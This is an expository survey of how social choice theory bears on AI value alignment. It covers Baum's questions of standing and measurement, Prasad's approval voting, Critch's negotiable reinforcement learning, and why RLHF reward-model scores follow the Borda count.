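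Some of the beings that might deserve standing cannot vote. About a quarter of humanity was under 15 when Baum wrote. He thought leaving children out might do little harm as long as their parents had standing, since parents care about their children's future. Future generations are in a worse position, because living people tend to give less weight to later events and because they may vastly outnumber the people alive now. Animals raise a similar problem. Farm robots that learned their values only from farm managers could treat livestock even more harshly than human workers do. If the robots also learned from the livestock, they might conclude that the animals should go free.

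AIs could be candidates for standing too, and anyone can copy an AI. If every copy had a vote, the copies could outvote all of humanity. Baum compares refusing them the vote for that reason to apartheid, under which a minority disenfranchised the majority.

Even one adult human's values are difficult to measure. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that records her driving will learn to speed, while a car that gives her a questionnaire will learn to save energy, and either result could be taken for her true values. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, which found annual rates from −6 per cent to infinity. At −6 per cent, a benefit ten years away counts for almost twice as much as the same benefit today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Some of this spread comes from comparing different goods, such as money and health,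 but Baum attributes much of it to how the rates were measured.

Baum points out that aggregation faces another difficulty besides the familiar cycles, because some people hold values that they refuse to trade against anything else. If one person thinks that nobody may ever pollute heavily and another that nobody may ever restrict driving, an AI that measures strength of feeling has to give both views infinite weight. The designer can cap the weights, but that misrepresents what both people believe. Microsoft's chatbot Tay aggregated more crudely. It learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, so a vocal minority who kept returning taught it obscenities that many other people did not want.

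### Can a superintelligence settle it?

Baum argued that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", even if the AI is much more intelligent than they are, because these decisions determine how it would do the figuring out. To extrapolate people's wishes, as CEV requires, the AI first needs a specification of whose wishes to extrapolate and how. For example, people could reflect alone or in discussion with others, for a short time or a long one. Yudkowsky favoured discussion because he expected company to make people nicer, but Baum pointed out that groups are also prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members.

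Baum also doubts that reflection always improves people's values. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. The example is weak evidence against CEV. Baum judges Benatar's conclusion by the common-sense morality that reflection is supposed to correct. Also, one philosopher's unusual view would not determine what an AI did if it acted only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Baum concedes that nobody may yet know whether such cases are typical. His argument about specifying the process is stronger, because it holds even if reflection always makes people wiser.

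### How much the first electorate matters

The argument applies to any vote, including a vote on who may vote. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, calls it circular to base these decisions on society's combined values, since the decisions determine what the combined values are. But this does not mean that the designer's first choice always controls the result.

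Suppose a designer gives the vote to 100 people, who then decide by majority whether to admit 100 others. If 60 of the original voters are in favour, the others get in. Now suppose the designer starts with all 200 instead. If the same 60 and 90 of the second group want the second group to keep the vote, it does so by 150 to 50. Both starting points lead to the same electorate. Something similar happened when male voters enfranchised women, an example Baum uses.

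If instead only 40 of the original 100 are in favour, the others are kept out, whereas an electorate of all 200 would have kept them in by 130 to 70. The designer's initial choice of voters then decides the matter, perhaps permanently. Animals and future people are in a still weaker position, since they cannot vote even if the designer includes them at the start, and someone has to choose a person to vote on their behalf.

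So letting society decide always depends on a prior choice, but that choice matters much more in some cases than in others. Baum's argument shows that designers can't avoid ethics altogether, but it is a weaker objection to the idea that people deserve a say. A designer who chooses an electorate usually doesn't know how it will answer most questions, and so imposes less than a designer who writes the answers. Baum accepts that social choice can reduce how much designers impose, although he thinks that in some cases, such as the treatment of future generations, it may make little difference whether the AI follows a vote or a fixed moral theory.

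His later paper gives a reason to doubt this defence. Several choices about standing and measurement are ethically respectable, so designers who can predict the results may choose whichever one gives them the outcome they want. Outsiders can also interfere. Baum imagines a country that builds a powerful AI to follow the values of all living humans. A rival country then kills the first country's population, and the AI adopts the values of the survivors. The designer could prevent this by fixing the list of voters on a certain date, but the AI would then need some way to represent the dead.

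### Prasad and the case for majority rule

Mahendra Prasad, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed that designers must impose some values to set up a vote. According to Baum, Prasad called this difficulty the "democratic imposition problem". In a 2018 chapter on social choice and value alignment, Prasad also discussed standing and measurement, but he was more hopeful than Baum about what voting theory could contribute.

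The chapter reviews Condorcet's paradox and the impossibility theorems of Arrow and Amartya Sen, along with three results that favour majority rule. May's theorem shows that, for a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats voters alike and options alike, and lets a single change of mind break a tie. The Rae–Taylor theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, majority rule gives someone who does not yet know which side they will be on the best chance of getting the outcome they vote for.

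Condorcet's jury theorem concerns questions with a right answer. If each voter is independently right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

The theorem seems a poor fit for values because it requires a right answer. In *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, Prasad (2019) responds with Condorcet's view that moral claims, like claims in physics, can be true with some probability. One scientist can verify a moral claim only weakly, but many independent judgments together might support it strongly. Prasad suggests that designers could use this as a practical method without accepting Condorcet's philosophy. This would provide the right answer needed to answer Baum's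 objection, but nobody could check whether voters do better than chance on moral questions, and if they do worse, adding voters makes the result worse.

Prasad (2019) accepts in *Rational group decision-making* that voting needs the right conditions, and gives the example of a class of three-year-olds deciding when to cross a road. They know little about traffic and copy a four-year-old bully, so a majority vote would be a bad method and the teacher should decide. Over time, the school can teach the children about roads and weaken the bully's influence, until each child can judge independently. The example is persuasive for road safety, but in a dispute about values, deciding which voters resemble the children is another choice about standing.

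### Approval voting

May's theorem and the other arguments for majority rule work best with two options, because majorities can form a cycle when there are three. To solve this, Prasad reinterpreted majority rule as the consent of the majority. Under approval voting, each voter approves any number of options, and the option with the most approvals wins.

In Prasad's example, three friends are ordering one pizza. Two prefer pepperoni to cheese but would accept either, and the third would accept only cheese. Pepperoni wins a vote on preferences by two to one. Under approval voting, cheese wins by three votes to two, so the friends order cheese, which all of them will eat.

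Approval counts are numbers, so they cannot form a cycle. Removing a losing option also leaves the other counts unchanged, as long as voters still approve the same options. Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so these results do not contradict it. An approval ballot records where the voter draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable options, which a ranking does not.

The result can depend heavily on that line. The table below uses the 23 voters on whom Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs disagree, and keeps their rankings unchanged.

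| Which options voters approve | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only their first choice | 8 | 9 | 6 | B |
| Their first and second choices | 12 | 15 | 19 | C |
| Only their first choice, except that the four CAB voters also approve A | 12 | 9 | 6 | A |

Any of the three options can win. This isn't a problem if each voter has a real line between what they approve and what they don't, because then only one row describes the voters correctly. Prasad compares approval to accepting a contract, and most people know which contracts they would sign. It is less clear what an annotator consents to by approving a chatbot's answer. If annotators draw the line in different places because they understand the instructions differently, the approval count will also reflect those differences in understanding.

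Prasad's evidence that the voting rule matters came from polls of Republican voters before the 2016 US presidential election. From July 2015 on, Donald Trump always led when pollsters asked for a first choice, usually with 20 to 30 per cent. He never led when they asked which candidates voters would be willing to support. On that question, he came last of four candidates in March and tied for last of three in April, before he secured the nomination. The two questions can therefore rank candidates in nearly opposite orders, but the polls cannot show who would have won under approval voting, because candidates would have campaigned differently.

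### From a constitution to a particular case

Prasad also adopted a four-stage sequence from Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls to give the constitution of a superintelligent AI a legitimate origin. In Rawls's version, people first choose principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, which hides who they will be in society. They then write a constitution that respects those principles. Legislators pass laws under the constitution, and finally judges and officials apply the laws to particular cases. The veil lifts a little at each stage. People know general facts about their society when they write the constitution, and they know every relevant detail only when they apply the laws to a case.

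In the kidney exchange, the sequence would begin with people agreeing on principles of fairness without knowing whether they would ever need a transplant. A constitution would then set who could vote on priorities and by what rule. Those voters would decide, perhaps by approval voting, which facts about patients could break ties, and the matching software would apply their decision to the pairs waiting that day. In the actual study, the researchers surveyed people about the tie-breaking and decided the earlier steps themselves.

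The sequence gives each of Baum's decisions a definite place, and people behind the veil have less reason to exclude others because they do not know their own position. But someone must first decide whom the veil covers. Rawls's parties do not know which generation they belong to, so they take future people into account without consulting them. Rawls did not extend the veil to animals. The veil is also a thought experiment, so an AI developer can only ask real people to imagine that they have forgotten who they are.

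### Gabriel's version of the question

In 2020 Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asked a wider audience of philosophers and AI researchers who has the right to decide which principles to build into AI, and whether the decision could be made without some people imposing their views on others. He argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true morality. He considered three ways to find them: looking for values that people already share, such as human rights, choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance, and combining people's views through social choice.

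Gabriel framed the problem more constructively than Baum. Baum had shown that designers must make a choice, and Gabriel asked what would make that choice acceptable to the people who have to live with it. He also suggested that AI might respect the interests of sentient beings or a set of basic rights. These would limit what AI could do regardless of what people wanted, and could protect animals without giving them a vote.

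Other economists and philosophers took up similar questions. Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish an AI's direct goals from its social goals, which fits Baum's example of a car that affects people outside it. Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, applied Rawls's thought experiment to choosing principles for AI.

### Voters who cannot label data

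*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment*, a 2024 position paper by Conitzer and colleagues, asks which humans should judge models, what form their feedback should take and how to combine it. These questions closely match Baum's standing, measurement and aggregation, though this could be a coincidence, since anyone who designs a vote has to ask something similar. As worded, the paper's first question is about which humans to ask, whereas Baum's was about who or what should count at all.

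RLHF is narrower still, because it gives standing only to the people a company hires as annotators, which excludes animals and people not yet born. Their interests can still influence a model, but this depends on whether annotators care about them or whether the people who write a constitution instruct the model to consider them. Baum calls this measurement by proxy, and he thought it needed its own rules about who the proxies are, which ordinary RLHF lacks.

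Proposals to make AI more democratic tend to include more of the people who are able to take part. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) adopts a definition of democracy as collective decision-making with "a kind of equality among the participants", which doesn't specify who the participants are. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council because developers' constitutions now steer the most powerful models. Such a council could give standing to many people who lack it today, but future people could only be represented by others.

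Baum lists work by several authors, himself included, on whether nonhumans should have standing and how to measure and combine their values. He also reports that work on AI ethics has generally concentrated on humans, and that in 2024 the few AI systems that used social choice were mainly for research. Ethicists therefore still discuss standing for those who cannot speak for themselves, but this has had little visible effect on how developers train models.

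Measurement has received more practical attention. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, questions the common assumption that a model aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values, which is the problem of the environmentalist who drives fast. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method that drafts a constitution from people's reasons for their choices and from their own statements about what a model should value. Aggregation often remains implicit. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, find that value alignment relies on combining people's views but frequently does so indirectly. (This is Kevin Baum, a different author.)

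### Did anyone use Prasad's proposals?

Researchers later applied approval voting to choices between complete policies for an AI agent. This is poor evidence of Prasad's influence, because Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn had published a book on the rule in 1983 and anyone in social choice would know it. Standard RLHF did not adopt approval voting. Its annotators compare or rank responses, which does not show whether they find any response acceptable. Prasad continued to recommend approval voting, and Foresight Institute's summary of one of his later talks calls it a significantly better tool for groups that must choose a single winner.

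*Representative Social Choice* cites the chapter among applications of social choice to alignment, but only in a list of related work. The citation doesn't show that anyone used the chapter's methods.

The four-stage sequence comes closest to being a dropped idea. There is no sign that anyone has trained a model by working through it from the veil of ignorance to particular cases, but parts of it have later counterparts. Weidinger and colleagues worked with the veil, and Constitutional AI applies general written principles to individual responses. Both could have arisen without Prasad's chapter, because Rawls was already famous and written rules are much older than AI. Developers have not adopted the order of the stages, in which people would agree on who may write the constitution, and by what procedure, before anyone drafts its principles.

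## Negotiable reinforcement learning: one agent for people with different beliefs

Prasad's four stages begin with an agreement among the people an AI will serve. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Andrew Critch (2017), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, studied what such an agreement should contain when there are only a few parties and any of them can walk away. His examples were two nations deciding whether to build a powerful AI system together and a couple buying a household robot. If the parties cannot agree on how the machine should treat their conflicting wishes, each may get a separate machine. Critch feared that nations would then race each other and neglect safety, so he wanted to make joint ownership more attractive.

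The Moral Machine and the kidney study modelled what people want. Critch considered parties who also disagree about what will happen, and showed that this changes how their joint agent should behave. Desai, Critch and Russell named the framework in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018) and tried it in a small simulation. They call the people an agent serves its principals.

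### Why fixed weights fail

A policy specifies what an agent does after every possible history of observations and actions. It is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. Each principal judges the policies in advance, using their own beliefs.

The economist John Harsanyi had shown that when principals share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, so negotiators would only have to agree on the weights. In Critch's counterexample, a robot divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. The cake will look either red or green to the robot. Neither owner cares about the colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

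Suppose Alice's utility has a fixed weight r and Bob's has 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). Whatever colour it sees, the robot therefore gives the whole cake to Bob if r is below a third, to Alice if r is above two thirds, and otherwise splits it.

The owners can do better by agreeing to what is in effect a bet on the cake's colour, where Alice gets the whole cake if it looks red and Bob gets it if it looks green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this to the 20 they would get from a split, but no fixed weights produce this agreement. Critch checks that using the colour to break ties at weights of exactly one third or two thirds does not help.

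### How the weights shift

Critch's main theorem says that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w_A and w_B, it always chooses the action that maximises

w_A · P_A(observations) · E_A(utility) + w_B · P_B(observations) · E_B(utility).

P_A is the probability Alice's beliefs assigned to everything the agent has observed so far, given its actions. E_A is the utility she would now expect from the action. Bob's terms are defined the same way.

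If the starting weights are equal and the cake looks red, Alice's effective weight is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90 per cent of the total weight, which is more than two thirds, so she gets the cake. If the owners had been only 60 per cent sure of their colours, her share of the weight would have risen to 60 per cent and the robot would have split the cake. The starting weights also matter, so the owner who predicts better does not always get the whole cake. If Alice had negotiated a starting weight of 0.9, leaving Bob with 0.1, a green cake would give both owners an effective weight of 0.09, and the robot would again split it.

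The proof uses an imaginary coin. Because the agent can choose between policies at random, the pairs of expected utilities it can offer form a convex region, and every Pareto-optimal pair maximises some weighted sum of the two expectations. A single owner would maximise the same sum if they believed that a hidden coin flip had decided whether the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts, or works as Bob believes and only his counts. This owner would use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each side of the coin after each observation, and the updated probabilities are the effective weights. The negotiated weights never change, and fixed weights fail only when the agent reapplies them to the utility each principal expects after an observation.

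Desai and colleagues tested this on a simulated frozen lake, where an agent moves from square to square. The first principal wanted it to reach one goal and believed that every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach a different goal and believed that each move had a 0.2 probability of slipping. When every move succeeded, the agent set off towards the second principal's goal but turned towards the first's after eight moves. The second principal had expected each move to succeed with probability 0.8, so eight successes multiplied the odds in favour of the first principal's belief by about six.

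When the lake really was slippery, the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero, and no later evidence could have restored it. An overconfident principal can therefore lose all influence after a single surprise.

There is also reason to doubt that the agent should settle such bets. In the cake example, at least one owner is badly wrong about the colour. The bet produces 30 units of utility in total whoever wins, while a split produces 40. If the two owners' utilities are comparable, they agree to waste a quarter of the benefit because each expects to win. This loss is reasonable if the bet is necessary to get two nations to cooperate. It is harder to defend when a designer is choosing on behalf of people who could not have opted out.

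### What the principals must settle first

The proposal needs identifiable principals with a stake in what the agent does, because the agent has to track each one's utility, beliefs and weight. Critch assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and still disagrees after taking this into account. If Alice learned that Bob had already seen the cake, she should revise her prediction rather than bet against him.

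Finally, the principals must agree on the policy before the agent observes anything, and then keep to it. In the frozen-lake runs, Desai and colleagues estimated what the losing principal expected at each step. These expectations fell sharply once the agent turned away or the weight reached zero, and the researchers worried that a principal in this position would be tempted to stop cooperating.

Critch listed several problems that the theorem leaves open. A policy that ignores Bob completely can be Pareto optimal, so the theorem does not establish which weights are fair, or whether both parties do better than they would without a deal. Principals may also lie. Suppose the starting weights are equal, Bob still gives red a 10 per cent chance, and Alice privately gives it 60 per cent. If she admits this, her share of the weight when the cake looks green is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or 31 per cent.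 This is just too little for a split, so she gets the cake only if it looks red and expects 18. If she claims 50 per cent, her share after green rises to 36 per cent and the robot splits the cake. She then expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26, while Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 18.

### Annotators are not principals

Standard RLHF includes none of these three things. The annotators are usually not the people who will live with the model's answers, and the fitting formula does not record which annotator made each choice. A comparison also does not separate beliefs from values. Someone who prefers an answer recommending a certain medicine may think that it works better, or may worry less about its side effects. The label contains no prediction that a later observation could test. Annotators also agree to follow a company's instructions rather than negotiating with one another over what the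 model should do.

A developer could change some of this by keeping each annotator's labels separate, asking for forecasts and giving more weight to annotators who forecast well. But this would copy Critch's formula without its justification. Bob can accept losing the cake because he agreed to a bet he expected to win. An annotator who never agreed to a bet has no reason to accept that a colleague should have more influence over what the model says about abortion because that colleague made better medical forecasts.

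### Multi-principal assistance games

In an assistance game, a robot works for a person whose goals it has to learn. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended this to several people with different goals. It focused on one of the problems Critch had left open, how to get people to reveal their preferences honestly.

In the experiment, two people each demonstrated a path through a small grid, and the robot inferred a single reward from both paths. One of them did best by demonstrating honestly when their goals overlapped, but did better by exaggerating when their goals were far apart, to pull the robot's compromise toward their own goal.

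Critch joined the project for a second version later that year. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proposed "collegial" mechanisms, in which people demonstrate their preferences through work that benefits them directly, so a misleading demonstration reduces that benefit. They calculated the effect for three people voting on three options by plurality, with ties broken at random. If the other two people vote for a voter's second and third choices, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, while a vote for the second choice makes it win. The voter does better by voting dishonestly whenever the second choice is worth more than the average of the three, which is true of a third of possible utilities. If voters also receive the value of whichever option they vote for, the fraction falls to a ninth.

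This remedy is hard to apply to RLHF, because annotators don't directly benefit from the responses they choose. Neither version cites the papers on negotiable reinforcement learning, although Stuart Russell co-wrote both versions and Critch co-wrote the second. Both versions also leave out disagreement about facts, and so leave out the shifting weights that result from it.

### Voting on whole policies

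*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) also considers one agent acting for several people, but everyone agrees on how actions change the world and only their rewards differ. Adding up the rewards is unsatisfactory because the result depends on their scales. Doubling one person's rewards leaves their favourite policy unchanged but can change the policy that maximises the sum. Someone's behaviour cannot reveal the right scale, so Alamdari and colleagues prefer voting rules that use only the order in which each person ranks the policies.

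There are too many policies to list on a ballot, so Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state. The possible combinations of frequencies form a geometric shape. A person's score for a policy is the share of the shape's volume taken up by policies they like no better than that one. The Borda count adds up these scores across people. Under approval voting, which Prasad had recommended for other choices, a person approves a policy if its score reaches a set threshold.

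Suppose three housemates share a cleaning robot, and each cares only about how much time it spends in their own room. The possible divisions of its time form a triangle, and a housemate whose room gets a fraction t of the time scores that division 1 − (1 − t)².

| Division of the robot's time | Borda total | Approvals at threshold 0.5 | Approvals at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third for each room | 1.67 | 3 | 0 |
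| Half each for two rooms | 1.50 | 2 | 2 |
| All for one room | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

Borda chooses the equal division. Approval voting can choose it too at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 the robot has to neglect somebody, because at most two housemates can approve the same division. Alamdari and colleagues prove that at a threshold of about 0.37 or lower, there is always a policy that everyone approves, however many people there are.

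These scores don't depend on the scale of anyone's rewards, but they depend on how the designer describes the robot's actions. Suppose the robot has two equally good programmes for the first room and the designer counts them as separate actions. A randomly chosen policy now spends half its time in that room on average, so any given amount of cleaning there ranks lower for the first housemate. The Borda count then gives that room no time and divides the robot's time between the other two. This is a new form of the Borda count's sensitivity to irrelevant alternatives.

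In simulations of an inspector who can check one of five warehouses at a time, Borda treated people much more equally than maximising total reward did. With five people who each cared about a different warehouse, the Gini index, on which 0 means perfect equality, was 0.02 under Borda and 0.44 under total-reward maximisation. The gap arose partly because the experiment gave people rewards on different scales, which is the problem the method addresses. The model had only 243 states and six actions, and Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, states or actions will require better algorithms.

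The paper cites neither negotiable reinforcement learning nor multi-principal assistance games. The kind of disagreement Critch considers would also be difficult to add. People who disagree about how the world works would assign different frequencies to the same policy, so they would not share a single shape to measure.

### Agents with several users

A second paper on the theorem, *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), suggested an office assistant controlled by a whole team, household robots shared by a family, and a security system for several companies or nations. Language-model agents have since made the shared office assistant practical. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a single agent whose users are independent principals with interests that may conflict, and cites Fickinger and colleagues for this scenario. The interfaces it evaluates still put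 messages from different people into a single user role. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) instead studies how an agent stays loyal to one principal while negotiating with someone else.

A team's assistant could meet Critch's conditions better than RLHF does. Its users are known and have a stake in its work, and on a long project it could record their predictions and check whose were right. A team of five can feasibly agree in advance, but the users of a public chatbot cannot. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes getting informed consent from every principal of a popular system, who may number in the millions, as highly impractical, if not impossible.

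Researchers therefore still ask how one agent should serve several principals, and the question suits shared agents better than it suited reward models. But neither multi-principal assistance games nor *Policy Aggregation* uses Critch's shifting weights, and both leave out the disagreement about facts that made those weights necessary. This suggests that later researchers dropped his theorem. A shared agent would give them a reason to return to it only if its users were willing to lose influence when their predictions failed.

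## What a reward model does when annotators disagree

Unlike Critch's principals, annotators do not bargain with each other before the agent acts, so the reward model has to combine their conflicting choices. In December 2023, three researchers at Berkeley and MIT explained what the model's scores measure when annotators disagree and why those scores follow the Borda count.

### How often annotators agree

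Two people who choose between two responses by flipping coins agree half the time, so the baseline for these agreement rates is 50 per cent.

The early RLHF papers measured agreement in different ways. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they themselves would judge good, and hired annotators because they could not make enough comparisons on their own, so they measured how often annotators agreed with researchers. This agreement had been low in an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. When an author and an annotator each picked the best of several summaries of a Reddit post, they chose the same one only 38 per cent of the time, though random choices among more than two summaries would also match less than half the time. To improve on this, Stiennon and colleagues gave annotators detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat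 room for questions.

Ouyang and colleagues compared the annotators who had produced the training data with one another, then did the same for a separate group. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared crowdworkers' choices with those of its Anthropic researchers. Anthropic had selected the crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication of their conversations with the model, and did not remove anyone for low agreement.

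Two later papers used human judgments to evaluate models. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) used two annotators for each pair and counted half a point when only one of them called a tie. *HREF* (2024) used four annotators for each pair and compared each annotator with the other three.

| Work | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators and researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers and other researchers | 73% |
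| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who produced training data | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who did not | 77% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Crowdworkers and researchers | 63% |
| *How Far Can Camels Go?* | Two annotators | 72% |
| *HREF* | One annotator and the other three | 67% |

Better instructions would probably not remove most of this disagreement. The researchers who wrote the instructions for the summaries agreed with one another no more often than annotators agreed with them. The 16 annotators for *HREF* had university degrees and had passed a test on ten easy pairs, but their agreement ranged from 59.5 to 74.3 per cent depending on the kind of task.

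The annotators in *How Far Can Camels Go?* agreed more often, 84 per cent of the time, on whether a single response was acceptable. This slightly supports Prasad's preference for approval ballots. But if most responses are acceptable, people will often agree on a yes-or-no question even when they judge carelessly.

An agreement rate does not show why people disagree. Suppose that one response in every pair is better and that each annotator independently picks it 84 per cent of the time. Two annotators then agree in 0.84² + 0.16² = 73 per cent of cases. The rate is the same if nobody makes mistakes but 84 per cent of people prefer one response and 16 per cent prefer the other. Asking the same people again would help separate the two explanations, because careless annotators would change some answers and dissenters would not.

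The usual reward model, like the kidney study's model, cannot distinguish these cases. With enough labels, the difference between the two scores approaches log(0.84 / 0.16), or about 1.66, in both.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects annotators' choices but that the reward model does not receive. Examples include the annotator's identity and, if some annotators judge helpfulness and others judge harm, the standard each one applies. Random lapses of judgment also count, so the definition covers both noise and real disagreement.

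In their model, a response y has utility u(y, h), where h is the hidden context. In each context the annotator chooses the response with the higher utility and splits ties evenly. The reward model's training data show only P(y over z), the share of contexts in which y beats z. If h adds normally distributed noise to each response's utility, the result is the Thurstone-Mosteller model that the Moral Machine researchers fitted to each voter.

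Their main example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Say that 80 per cent of customers come from richer families. To put numbers on the example, suppose these customers each lose 1 from having to read about the grant, while each of the other 20 per cent gains 10. The average effect of including the information is

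0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2,

so on average customers are better off with it. But four labels in five go against it, and the reward model scores it log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39 relative to leaving it out. Reinforcement learning then teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. The labels would be the same if the poorer students gained 1,000, because a comparison records only which response someone prefers.

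If customers instead rated each response on a common scale, ordinary least-squares regression would estimate the average ratings and favour the grant information. This requires one person's 10 to mean the same as another's, an assumption Arrow refused to make. The problem is also less serious when the reward model has access to the context. If poorer students mention money in their questions, the model can learn that people who ask such questions want to hear about grants.

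### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by Borda count whatever the hidden context is (Theorem 3.1). Halpern and colleagues give a shorter proof that uses only the condition for the best fit.

Take one prompt, and suppose that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often. Write σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), so that σ(r(y) − r(z)) is the share of comparisons with z that the scores predict y will win. Raising r(y) slightly changes the loss from this pair in proportion to

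σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z),

the predicted share minus the actual one. At the best fit, no small change to r(y) can reduce the total loss, so these differences must add up to zero over all the other responses z. For every response y, therefore,

sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum of P(y over z).

The right-hand side is the Borda count, up to a change of scale. The scores may predict individual comparisons badly, but the total they predict for each response must be correct.

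We still need to show that a higher total means a higher score. If we add a comparison of y with itself to both sides, counted as half a win, the left-hand side becomes f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all the responses z, including y. Since f is the same for every response and increases with t, one response has a larger total than another exactly when it has a higher score.

For example, the best-fitting scores for the 23 voters whose majorities form a cycle are about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A, which rank the options in the Borda order.

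| Contest | Actual share | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 52% | 44% |
| B over C | 57% | 49% |
| C over A | 65% | 57% |

Each prediction is eight points too low, but the errors cancel out in each response's average. C, for example, does better against A than the scores predict and worse against B, and its average is 54 per cent in both columns. The fitted order contradicts two of the three majorities, while the ranked-pairs order contradicts only one.

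The scores also determine how far reinforcement learning moves the language model. If this training reaches its optimum, a response's new probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(r(y) / β), where β is again the strength of the drift penalty. Suppose the three responses start out equally likely. Although C beat B by only 25 Borda points to 24, C ends up with 62 per cent of the probability when β is 0.1, while B gets 35 per cent and A gets 3. When β is 0.02, C gets 95 per cent and B gets nearly all the rest.

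### The idealised conditions

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, so that the actual shares are known exactly. It also assumes that each response's score can be set independently of the others. Neither assumption holds in practice. Annotators see only a few responses to each prompt, and one neural network scores all the responses, so changing its score for one also changes its scores for others. Halpern and colleagues report that such a model can even score one response above another when every annotator prefers the other.

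There may also be no best fit. If all annotators prefer the same response in a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows and never reaches a minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores, which does not change the Borda order.

A response's Borda count also depends on which other responses it is compared with. In training, these are whichever responses the developer sampled, and adding near-copies of one of them can change the scores.

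Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on an artificial problem in which the responses are numbers from 0 to 1. A response below 0.8 is worth its own number to everyone. A response of 0.8 or more is worth twice its number half the time and nothing the other half, so its average value is still its own number. Average utility therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1, but the Borda count drops sharply at 0.8. A response just below 0.8 wins about 90 per cent of its comparisons, while one just above wins only about 45 per cent. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count rather than average utility.

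This supports the theorem where its conditions nearly hold, but it doesn't show how closely a large reward model trained on sparse data follows the Borda count.

### A result from tournaments

Zermelo published the equation between predicted and actual wins in a 1929 paper on calculating tournament results. When everyone plays everyone else, the equation implies that Bradley-Terry ratings rank players by their total wins.

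Halpern and colleagues point out that Zermelo and those who later found the same equation, Bradley and Terry in 1952 and Ford in 1957, all assumed that the chances of winning follow a Bradley-Terry model. Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983), who restated the equation, assumed this too. The assumption is reasonable for players with fixed skill, but it rules out majorities that form a cycle. Anderson and three colleagues published their version in 2009, in a paper on Borda voting and Zermelo's rankings.

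Siththaranjan and colleagues cite neither Zermelo nor Anderson. They credit a 2014 paper by Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results, but point out that it did not consider hidden context. The mathematics was therefore at least partly a rediscovery. Their contribution was to apply it to RLHF, where the shares come from people with different aims, and to work out the consequences. Later papers on alignment, including *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, usually credit them for the connection.

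### What comparisons cannot reveal

It is tempting to conclude that a reward model simply follows the majority, but this is not quite right. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three responses:

- The first is worth 10 to 60 per cent of people and nothing to the rest.
- The second is worth 3 to 90 per cent and 1 to the rest.
- The third is worth 2 to everyone.

The three responses have average utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2, and the majority vote on each pair agrees with this order. The first response beats each of the others with 60 per cent of the vote, and the second beats the third with 90 per cent. But the second response wins 65 per cent of its comparisons on average and the first wins only 60 per cent, so the reward model gives the second response the highest score.

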